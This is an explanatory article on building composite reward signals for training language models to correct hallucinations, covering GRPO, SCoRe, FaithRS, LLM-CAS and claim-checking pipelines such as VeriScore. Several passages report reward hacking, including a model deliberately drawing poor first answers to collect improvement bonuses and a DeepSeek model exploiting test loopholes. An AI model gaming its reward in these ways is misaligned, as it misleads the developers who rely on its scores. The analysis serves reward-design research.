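# Combining automatic scores for hallucination, relevance and fluency into a reward for training models to correct their outputs

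## Background: hallucination, automatic evaluators and training by reward

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The text is usually fluent but sometimes false. One way to reduce these errors is training by reward, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, another program scores each answer, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The same method can train a model to correct its own drafts, provided that good corrections raise the score. Developers can compute this score by combining several automatic measurements: how much of the answer is false or unsupported, whether it addresses the question, how informative it is, and how well it reads.

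### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Hallucination usually means a statement in a model's output that is false or that the source text given to the model does not support. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage in a summary that the document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors as well.

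Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source text. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a news article reports that TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected, but the model's summary states that the company exceeded expectations. A checker can catch this error by reading the article. Factuality is agreement with the world. A model makes a factual error if it names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won, and a checker needs outside records to catch it.

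A reply can be factual without being faithful to the supplied text. Suppose the passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a researcher on summarization might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. A faithfulness score therefore doesn't measure factuality, and a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless readers know what the model's statements were checked against.

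The literature uses these terms more loosely. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into the same two types, but *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also counts an answer as unfaithful if it ignores an instruction, such as a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence. A program that checks statements against a text would pass that paragraph. The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are used even less consistently. In work on summarization, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, while in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) it is one that nobody could verify from the model's training data.

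Readers can't detect any of these errors from how fluent the text is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They partly blame how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that admits ignorance. If such scoring encourages hallucination, a different score might discourage it, which is the case for including a measure of hallucination in the training reward.

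### Evaluators, and why people cannot do the scoring

An evaluator is any automatic scorer of outputs, and the type of score varies. A judge is a language model prompted to assess an output, either by rating it (from 0 to 10, say) or by picking the better of two outputs. A trained detector gives the probability that a passage is hallucinated. A probe also gives this probability, but it is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input instead of its text. A claim-checking pipeline such as VeriScore splits the output into claims (single checkable statements), looks for evidence on each one, and returns the number of supported claims and the total number of claims. The output's factual precision is the first number divided by the second.

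People can do the same work more reliably, but they cost more. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to split model-written biographies into claims and check each claim against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged between 110 and 155 words, and each cost about $4 to check. That is affordable for a test but too expensive for training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained a fairly small model on roughly 4,000 prompts, with four sampled outputs for each. At $4 per output, human checks of those 16,000 outputs would have cost $64,000 and taken at least 2,500 hours. That covers only one training run, and the team compared five versions of its reward. The scores are also needed during training, because each update changes the model that writes the next outputs. The team also reports no human validation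 of its final results, because of the cost.

Automatic evaluators also make mistakes. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of their check that came within 2% of the human score, but that figure is for a model's average score over many biographies, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Training rewards each output separately, so an error in scoring one output directly affects the update.

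### Training by reward, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying outputs and receiving scores for them. The model is called the policy, and the score for an output is called the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a popular method for using rewards to update the policy. Older methods train a second large network to predict the expected reward for each prompt. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each output with others the policy generated for the same prompt.

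Take a prompt that asks for a short biography, and let the reward be factual precision. The policy writes four biographies of ten claims each, and the evaluator finds evidence for nine, six, five and two of the claims. The rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.25. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

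advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Output | Claims supported | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The update raises the probability of the text in A and B and lowers that of C and D, with A and D changing most. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push any one word's probability too far in a single update. The policy then writes new outputs for the next prompts, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token (word or piece of a word) in an output receives the same value. The one unsupported claim in A therefore gains probability along with the nine supported ones. Training begins to separate supported from unsupported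 claims only over many groups, as unsupported claims turn up more often in low-scoring outputs than in high-scoring ones.

The advantages depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared distances would change the 1.4 in the table to 1.21 but leave the ranking unchanged. Whether to divide by the standard deviation at all matters more. If a judge had given the four biographies 0.557, 0.551, 0.549 and 0.543, the advantages would be exactly those in the table, although such small differences may be only noise in the judge's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this bias toward prompts with little variation, and some variants of GRPO, including the one used by Chen and colleagues at Meta, leave out the division. However, leaving it out gives less weight to hard prompts on which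 only a few outputs succeed. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, as *RePO* (2025) observes. An evaluator that passes every output is therefore useless for training, even when it is right to pass them all.

Most such training also charges the policy for drifting from its starting point. The charge is a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over the same outputs. The quantity that training tries to raise becomes

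average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the divergence, one takes outputs that the policy has written, divides the probability that the policy gives each one by the probability that the starting model gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. An output that training has made a hundred times as probable contributes about 4.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β at 0.001 for the larger of their two models, which makes the charge for that output less than 0.005, against a reward of either 0 or 1. At such settings the penalty is a light brake.

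In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for using a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason matters a good deal when the reward comes from automatic evaluators, because their developers have usually tested them on ordinary text, not on the strange text a long training run may produce.

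Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected output for the same prompt. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. An evaluator can choose the pairs in advance, but the model generates no new outputs during training, so the pairs are not updated as the model changes.

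### Why one score is not enough

A model can avoid making false claims by returning an empty answer or saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues remark that a model which always said "I don't know" would make no errors. Factual precision has a milder form of this weakness. Min and colleagues warn that a model may raise its score by declining to answer or by stating fewer facts. Chen and colleagues at Meta add that an answer with one correct fact is much easier to produce than an answer with fifty, though both would have perfect precision.

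If we replace biography D in the worked example with a single true sentence, the sentence gets a reward of 1.0 because its only claim is supported, and the group mean rises to 0.75. The sentence now has the largest advantage, about +1.2, while the biography with nine supported claims gets +0.7, and B, which was above average before, falls to −0.7. A very short answer only has to turn up occasionally by chance, and each time it does, the update makes short answers more common.

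Published rankings show that a model with a low hallucination rate is not necessarily useful. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a 2026 benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, so refusing to answer does not raise the rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) implies about 12 wrong answers, more than half of the 21 questions it did not get right. A developer who chose by hallucination rate alone would therefore prefer LFM3-1.7B to Claude Fable 5.2.

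An obvious fix is to reward detail too, for example by adding 0.05 for each supported claim. The nine-claim biography then scores 1.35 and the single true sentence 1.05, which is the intended order. The bonus has to be large enough, because at 0.01 per claim the single sentence still wins, 1.01 to 0.99. But even with the larger bonus, an irrelevant answer can win. A biography of a different, better-documented person, with ten supported claims out of ten, would score 1.5. Chen and colleagues at Meta imagine the extreme case, a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question and scores very well on both precision and detail.

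Milder irrelevance is common in practice. Min and colleagues' annotators marked roughly one claim in six as irrelevant in biographies from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it writes, often because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person. The annotators could exclude those claims themselves, but a reward based only on an automatic truth check would credit every true one. Disconnected true sentences on the right subject could also score well on truth, detail and relevance together without forming readable prose, so some designers add a score for fluency.

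These repairs are forms of composite reward, a single number per output computed from two or more evaluator scores, often as a weighted sum. The Meta team's reward, which later reproducers called FactGRPO, combines factual precision, relevance and the number of supported claims. Training still optimizes the policy for that number, which is a proxy for what the designers want. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, uses the term reward hacking for cases where a policy improves a measured objective by exploiting the measure's omissions or quirks, without improving the intended outcome. The survey cites a test of tool use in which a DeepSeek model exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a related model, trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one family of models on one test, and the survey treats it as only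 suggestive.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the problem to persist. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. A real training run reaches only a small part of that space, and they also show that useful unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies. The theorem therefore does not rule out using any particular composite reward, but it does rule out a general guarantee, so designers have to train against a reward and examine what the model writes.

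## Defining a correction and rewarding the improvement

Correcting a hallucination involves two outputs, a draft and a revision. Before choosing evaluators, a designer has to decide what will revise the draft, which changes count as success, and whether to reward the quality of the revision alone or its improvement over the draft. The last choice can make a model's drafts worse.

### Who makes the correction

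The simplest corrector is the model that wrote the draft. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that uses this approach. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answers a mathematics problem, then receives a prompt to rewrite its solution because it might contain an error. The prompt is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model has to find any mistake without help. Before training, the model solved 52.6% of the test problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% after trying to correct itself.

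Correction is easier with outside help. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe FaithRS, a system for answering questions about satellite and aerial images. A separate detector reads the model's reasoning and reports the type of error, its likely cause and the visual evidence against it. The model then revises its response. During training the detector also sees the right answer, which is not available for new questions.

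A second model can also do the rewriting, and Welleck and colleagues trained one for this in 2023. The SCoRe paper tested a one-model version of that approach, in which the model learns from a fixed set of wrong answers paired with right ones. The model got better at correcting drafts it had written before this training but worse at correcting its current drafts, which had changed during training.

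*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the computation that produces the text. A language model computes each word through layers of small numerical units called neurons, whose outputs are called activations. Steering shifts these activations while the model runs. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the same precomputed vector for every input, while SADI (*Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, 2024) adapts the shift to the input by a fixed rule. LLM-CAS instead trains a small controller by reinforcement learning to choose the shift. All three methods add computation every time the model answers. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* avoids this by training the effect of steering into the model's weights, and reports about 30% to 40% less hallucination on short factual questions, with the model abstaining when it doesn't know.

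### What counts as success

Accuracy after revision depends on both how many wrong answers a model fixes and how many right answers it breaks. Before SCoRe training, Gemini fixed 4.6% of the problems on its second attempt and broke 15.8%, so its accuracy fell by 11.2 points. After training, it fixed 5.8% and broke 1.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving right answers alone, which a designer who counted only successful fixes would have missed.

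*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) bases the reward for a revision on whether the answer was right before and after it. A revision that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus, while one that leaves it wrong gets a small penalty. Revising an answer that was already right also gets a penalty, even if the answer stays right, and the penalty is large if the revision makes it wrong. If the model doesn't revise its draft, the reward is zero.

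That scheme suits problems with one checkable answer. A longer text contains many claims, and a revision may fix two of them while adding a new error. The designer must also decide how to treat a false claim that the model can't replace with a true one. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses separate probes to score retractions, which withdraw a false claim, and corrections, which replace it with a true one. LLM-CAS gives the whole output one hallucination score, so deleting a false sentence can earn as much reward as correcting it.

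### Paying for the revision or for the improvement

The obvious reward is the quality of the final answer. SCoRe's developers tried this and found that accuracy rose on both attempts while the gap between them didn't. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then hardly change it, which scores just as well on the training problems as learning to correct. They therefore added a bonus to the second attempt:

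bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, and α was 10. Without the bonus, final accuracy fell from 64.4% to 62.6%, and the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.6.

A bonus for improvement is risky when the policy also writes the draft, because a worse draft leaves more room to improve. In SCoRe, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 11 from the scores and bonus, while two right answers earn 2. Training on that total would favor getting the first answer wrong. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt earns nothing from the bonus.

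Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, saw the problem in a model that locates a named part of an object in a picture, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box, criticizes it and draws a final box, and the main score is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. In one version of the reward, the bonus was the final overlap minus the first, or zero if that was negative. The first boxes improved for a while, then their overlap collapsed toward zero as the model learned to start badly and collect the bonus. Mehrab and colleagues fixed this by computing in advance how well another model did on each picture. The bonus now covers only the amount by which the final box beats both the other model's result and the trained model's own first box.

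FaithRS rewards both the final state and the change. It gives a weight of 0.40 to a right final answer, 0.20 to the faithfulness of the final reasoning, 0.20 to the change in faithfulness, and 0.10 each to correct format and to not changing a right answer to a wrong one. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1. The change term is 1.00 for a rise of at least 0.4, 0.50 for no change and 0 for a fall of at least 0.2, with steps in between.

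Suppose two responses to the same question both end with the right answer and clean reasoning. The first was clean from the start, so its two faithfulness terms add up to 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.30. The second began with the most serious kind of hallucination, which scores 0, and was then repaired, so its terms add up to 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.40. If they tie on everything else, the repaired response gets a higher reward. FaithRS compares responses within a group, as GRPO does, so a response that was clean from the start can score below the group's average and become less likely.

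Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that hallucination in the first responses stayed high throughout training, which they attribute to the difficulty of the training questions. The reward may also have contributed. In their ablations, they removed reinforcement learning or self-reflection as a whole, so the effect of the change term is unknown.

### How LLM-CAS works

In LLM-CAS, a frozen model generates the draft (Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat in the main experiments). The controller is the policy, and it can't make the draft worse.

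The frozen model first answers the prompt normally, and an evaluator scores this draft. The controller then receives a numerical summary of the prompt, the draft's scores, the best scores so far and the number of steps taken. The controller first picks a group of neurons with a shared function, such as handling language. A second part of the controller picks an operation, such as adding noise, scaling the neurons' activations or setting them to zero, and its strength. A mask narrows the group to the neurons that matter most for this input. The frozen model answers again under the disturbance, the evaluator scores the new answer, and the controller may try again. The disturbance is temporary, so the model's weights don't change.

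For open-ended questions the evaluator is a judge, another copy of Llama-2-7B, prompted to score each answer for hallucination, relevance and fluency. It is therefore roughly as capable as the model it grades. Write H, R and F for the three scores, with 0 for the draft and t for the answer at step t. The reward is

reward = w_h × (H₀ − H_t) + w_r × (R_t − R₀) + w_f × (F_t − F₀) + exploration bonus

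The subtraction in the first term is reversed so that the term is positive when hallucination falls. The second and third terms are positive when relevance and fluency rise. The three weights w set how large a drop in one score the controller can offset with a gain in another.

The exploration bonus is a positive amount meant to encourage new strategies. Zhang and colleagues add it particularly when an action fails to improve on the best hallucination score so far. There is a reason for this: a controller that has found one disturbance that works may otherwise repeat it and never find a better one. But a payment triggered by failure also makes failure more attractive. Suppose that w_h is 1, the best hallucination score so far is 0.30, and a failure earns a bonus of 0.05. An answer that lowers the score to 0.28 then earns exactly as much as one that raises it to 0.33, if relevance and fluency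 are equal. An answer that merely ties the record earns more than either. Improving on the record pays only if

w_h × improvement > bonus

so small improvements near the end of the search are the ones the controller would learn to avoid. The main text of the paper gives no value for the bonus, on which the size of this effect depends.

A classic result in reinforcement learning, from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), shows how to add rewards that guide an agent toward its goal without changing which policy is best. The method assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state the agent can be in. The extra reward for each move is γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards. An agent that moves backward therefore loses the reward it gained by moving forward. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy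 invariance under reward transformations*, describes how researchers in the 1990s rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. A bonus for failing to improve also lacks an offsetting penalty. *ReflexiCoder* (2026), a system for correcting computer code, instead penalizes a revision that brings no improvement, unless the code already has the maximum score.

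### Whether score changes remove the judge's bias

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be biased. They argue that rewarding changes in its scores, rather than the scores themselves, reduces the effect of any systematic bias. This is true of one kind of bias, but that kind would have done little harm even if the scores themselves were rewarded.

Let H(y) be the true amount of hallucination in an output y. The judge's score J(y) can differ from it in two ways:

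J(y) = H(y) + b + e(y)

Here b is a constant, the same for every output, as with a judge that is always one point too strict. The other error, e(y), depends on the output, as with a judge that gives better scores to confident prose. If y₀ is the draft, the reward for reducing hallucination is

J(y₀) − J(y) = [H(y₀) − H(y)] + [e(y₀) − e(y)]

and b has gone, as the argument requires. Training, however, depends on which candidate corrections score higher than others. For two candidates A and B with the same draft, the difference in reward is

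[J(y₀) − J(A)] − [J(y₀) − J(B)] = J(B) − J(A) = [H(B) − H(A)] + [e(B) − e(A)]

The draft no longer affects the comparison, so A and B rank as they would if the reward were the judge's raw score with the sign reversed. b cancels in that case too. The error that depends on the output remains, and subtracting the draft's score does not reduce it.

For example, a draft might have a true hallucination level of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Candidate A corrects most of the errors and has a true level of 2. Candidate B keeps nearly all of them and has a true level of 5, but states them more confidently. The judge scores every text one point too high, but also subtracts 4 points from B's hallucination score because of its confident tone.

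| Output | True hallucination | Judge's score | Reward from the raw score | Reward from the change | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 6 | 7 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 2 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 5 | 2 | −2 | 5 | 1 |

B beats A by one point under either reward. Making the judge less strict would lower all its scores by one without changing the gap. A controller trained on these scores would learn to produce confident errors with either reward.

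The same holds for the weighted sum of all three scores, since the draft's part of the sum is again a constant. It even holds for SCoRe's bonus. After a wrong first attempt, a right second attempt gets a reward of 11 and a wrong one gets 0. After a right first attempt, the rewards are 1 and −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus makes the second attempt's score count eleven times as much.

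Subtracting the draft's score can still help. Some prompts produce more hallucination than others, and the subtraction removes part of that variation, which makes the rewards less noisy. LLM-CAS needs this less because it trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps the reward-predicting network that GRPO drops. That network receives the draft's scores as input and could learn to account for them. The subtraction also changes the ranking when candidates start from different drafts, as in FaithRS, and it could affect how many steps a controller takes if that number isn't fixed.

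Some judge models make consistent errors, while others favour particular models. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared the marks that people and thirteen judge models, including Llama-2-7B, gave to nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Only GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models ten times the size of the LLM-CAS judge agreed very closely with people. Some weaker judges still ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, because their errors were consistent across models. Others, such as Google's small Gemma 2B, overrated some models and badly underrated others. The judges in this study were also given the correct answers, whereas the LLM-CAS judge scores an answer from the prompt alone.

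Zhang and colleagues refined the judge's prompt several times and report that, in informal checks, its scores correlated reasonably well with human assessments. They left a full comparison with human assessments outside the scope of the work, so there is no estimate of e(y), the part of the judge's error that can mislead training.

### What LLM-CAS achieved

The table gives the main results for Llama-2-7B-chat, in percent. The first four tests are multiple choice. TriviaQA scores count exact matches with known answers, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column comes from the SADI paper and gives results for the version of SADI that acts on attention heads, the model components that relate words to each other.

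| Test | No correction | CAA | LLM-CAS | SADI, attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 65.06 | 74.65 | 76.04 | 79.75 |
| SST-2 | 88.63 | 91.16 | 91.30 | 92.20 |
| BoolQ | 70.52 | 74.98 | 74.47 | 74.35 |
| Winogrande | 50.91 | 52.64 | 52.90 | 53.04 |
| Average of these four | 68.78 | 73.36 | 73.68 | 74.84 |
| TriviaQA | 41.60 | 43.20 | 44.31 | 44.00 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 66.83 | 71.60 | 75.12 | 77.72 |
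| TruthfulQA, informative | 99.51 | 83.84 | 94.22 | 98.53 |

The largest gain, almost 11 points on StoryCloze, is weak evidence about the composite reward, because the reward on multiple-choice tests depended only on whether the model chose the correct option, not on the judge's scores for hallucination, relevance and fluency. In StoryCloze, the model picks the more plausible of two endings to a short story, which isn't a test of hallucination in the usual sense. LLM-CAS also raised another model's score on this test, taking Mistral-7B from 21.51% to 34.41%. Guessing would score about 50%, so something other than hallucination probably held that model back.

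Even at improving multiple-choice answers, the controller averages only 0.32 points more than CAA, which adds the same vector every time and needs no reinforcement learning. Without StoryCloze, CAA is very slightly ahead. The learned choices matter within LLM-CAS, since replacing them with random actions cut the average to 65.70, below the uncorrected model's average.

Zhang and colleagues also report that LLM-CAS clearly beats SADI, but they use figures for the version of SADI that acts on individual neurons, which is the closer match to their own method. The SADI paper's own scores for the attention-head version are higher than those of LLM-CAS on every row of the table except BoolQ and TriviaQA.

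The open-ended tests are more relevant to the composite. The TriviaQA score rose by 2.71 points. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose by 8.29 points, while the share of informative ones fell by 5.29. The benchmark's combined measure, the product of the two shares, rose from 66.50 to 70.78, about half the gain in truthfulness. Two models trained for the purpose scored these answers, so the result doesn't depend on the judge used in training, although both are also built on Llama-2-7B.

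The drop in informativeness is to be expected, because the reward has no term for informativeness and an evasive answer can still be truthful, relevant and fluent. The attention-head version of SADI lost only about one point of informativeness, with a larger gain in truthfulness, so making Llama-2 more truthful did not require such a large drop.

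## Building the scores for hallucination, relevance and fluency

LLM-CAS prompts one small language model to score hallucination, relevance and fluency. This takes few resources, but the scores are not very dependable. Other developers use more resources for web searches, human-labelled training data or a second answer to compare with.

### Asking a judge for a rating

A judge model can rate hallucination in one call, without search or labelled data. If the prompt includes a source text, the judge can compare the answer with it, and the score measures faithfulness to that text. Without a source text, the judge relies on its own memory, so it will miss any factual error it shares with the policy. Chen and colleagues at Meta ruled out a plain judge for factuality because even the best models of 2025 hallucinated too much to assess long answers reliably.

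Ratings also tend to cluster. In a side analysis, the Meta team asked Llama-3.1-70B to rate, from 0 to 10, how much their trained model's reasoning had helped it give factual, detailed and relevant answers. The judge gave 9 in the vast majority of cases and 8 in the rest. The team left the result out of the main paper because the judge might have no reliable way to tell whether the reasoning had helped. These ratings were of reasoning rather than hallucination, but a hallucination score that clustered this tightly would be nearly useless for GRPO, because four outputs all rated 9 would each get an advantage of zero.

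A hallucination score can even be inverted, so that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models, with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each, and found this inversion in judge ratings and two other methods. The best of the six ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flipping the sign fixes an inverted score, but the developer needs labelled answers to detect the inversion, and a policy trained on the score before then would learn to make errors.

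### Checking claims one at a time

VeriScore, the claim-checking pipeline that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, introduced, compares an answer with search results instead of a model's memory. Suppose someone asks what Bellevue Hospital is and receives this answer:

> Bellevue Hospital is in Manhattan and opened in 1736 as an almshouse. Walking its halls is like stepping into history. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked there as a psychiatrist.

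The claim about Quine is a real hallucination. Chen and colleagues got it from Llama-3.1-8B before they trained it.

The first step is extraction. A language model works through the answer one sentence at a time, with the question and a few neighbouring sentences for context, and lists the verifiable claims. Each claim should describe a single event or state and make sense by itself, so the model replaces "there" with the hospital's name. It skips opinions, advice and figures of speech, which rules out the second sentence. Next, the pipeline submits each claim to Google as a query and keeps the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. A second model then compares each claim with its results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. A correct check would give these labels:

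| Sentence | Extracted claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bellevue Hospital is in Manhattan. | supported |
| 1 | Bellevue Hospital opened in 1736 as an almshouse. | supported |
| 2 | none | |
| 3 | Willard Van Orman Quine worked at Bellevue Hospital as a psychiatrist. | unsupported |

Factual precision is 2/3, or 0.67, and the detail level is 2.

To rank models, VeriScore also computes a recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a constant K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to questions of that kind. The final score is

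F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For LongFact, a set of questions much like the one about Bellevue, K was 32. The answer above would have a recall of 2/32 and an F1 of 0.11, and fixing the claim about Quine would raise the F1 only to 0.17. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula penalizes short answers that are to the point. The Meta team considers K "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. Others, including *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs the pipeline on GPT-5, still use the F1 version.

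Metropolitansky and Larson point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that errors in extraction carry through to the score. SAFE, a pipeline that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the answer contained only one other claim and that claim was false, its precision would be 4/5, compared with 1/2 if the Longwood statement were counted once.

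An "unsupported" claim is also not necessarily false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and 42% were impossible to decide. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore combines the last two groups as "unsupported". The claims it supports tend to read like an encyclopedia. It rejected a claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era because no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. Training a policy on this score can therefore discourage true statements that a search snippet can't confirm.

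### Making claim checks fast enough for training

A typical VeriScore check takes about 100 seconds, according to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). A typical response has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so the pipeline makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to check 400 responses, or about $2.60 each, when they used OpenAI's models for both extraction and verification. At that price, checking the 16,000 outputs in the Meta training run would have cost about $41,500, compared with $64,000 for human checkers. Song and colleagues avoided this expense by training two small open models to do both steps.

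Time was the harder problem for the Meta team, which measured about 2 minutes per check. At that speed, checking 16,000 outputs one after another would take 22 days. Most of that time is spent waiting, because the original program finishes one sentence or claim before starting the next. The team's version extracts claims from all the sentences together, runs the searches in parallel, and then verifies all the claims together. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, running on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs, handle the requests. An average check takes less than 5 seconds, so checking all 16,000 outputs would take less than a day.

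This version makes about as many model calls as before, so the speed comes largely from hardware. Training the policy took another 32 H100s and generating outputs took 8 more, so nearly half of the 72 GPUs were used to check claims. For the final evaluation, the team used the original VeriScore with its two small models, to avoid scoring the trained policy with exactly the same evaluator used in training.

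To reduce the number of calls, VeriFastScore searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, then gives the whole response and all the search results to one model with 8 billion parameters, which writes out the claims and their labels in a single pass. This cut the average time per check from about 104 seconds to 23. The paper reports a speed-up of 6.6 times, although these averages imply about 4.5. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 when averaged over each model's responses, but at only 0.80 for single responses, which are what a training reward has to score. Rajendhran and colleagues consider it still too slow for reinforcement learning because it has to write out every claim. They also tried a version that outputs only the score, but it was less accurate.

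A general model can't easily replace this specialized one. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few examples and asked it to do the same task in one pass, its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with VeriScore's. Some training systems don't extract claims and check only whether the retrieved documents contradict any part of the response.

### Detectors that mark unsupported text

If the task comes with a source text, as in summarization, an evaluator doesn't need web searches. A span detector compares the output with the source and marks the passages that the source doesn't support. This suits correction because the marks show what needs to change. But it measures only faithfulness to the source, so a summary that repeats an error in its source will pass.

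The detector is usually trained on RAGTruth, a dataset of model-written summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions based on structured data, in which people have marked the unsupported spans. In one description, a model wrote that a restaurant in Santa Barbara offers "takeout options, and catering services", but the business data doesn't list catering. The detector should mark "catering services", a span of 17 characters.

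In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a detector called RL4HS on this dataset. The detector writes out its reasoning before it lists the spans, and its reward is span-F1, which is F1 computed over characters. If it marks all 38 characters of the quoted phrase, its precision is 17/38, its recall is 1, and its reward is 0.62. If the text has no hallucination and the detector marks nothing, the reward is 1.

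This reward biases the detector toward marking nothing, because an empty list gets the full reward on a clean text, while on a flawed text the detector has to find the exact words. Su and colleagues found that empty lists received higher advantages on average whether or not they were right, and that recall fell as training went on. Lowering the reward for a correct empty list doesn't help. On a clean text the possible rewards are 1 and 0, and if the 1 becomes 0.5, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the same advantages. The team therefore halved the advantages for clean texts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average recall rose from 47.3 to 51.2, precision fell from 64.9 to 62.9, and span-F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9.

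A larger version with 14 billion parameters reached 58.3. OpenAI's o3 scored 51.2 and GPT-5 scored 42.2. GPT-5's recall was 71.2 and its precision was 30.0, so it found most of the unsupported text but also marked a lot of supported text as unsupported.

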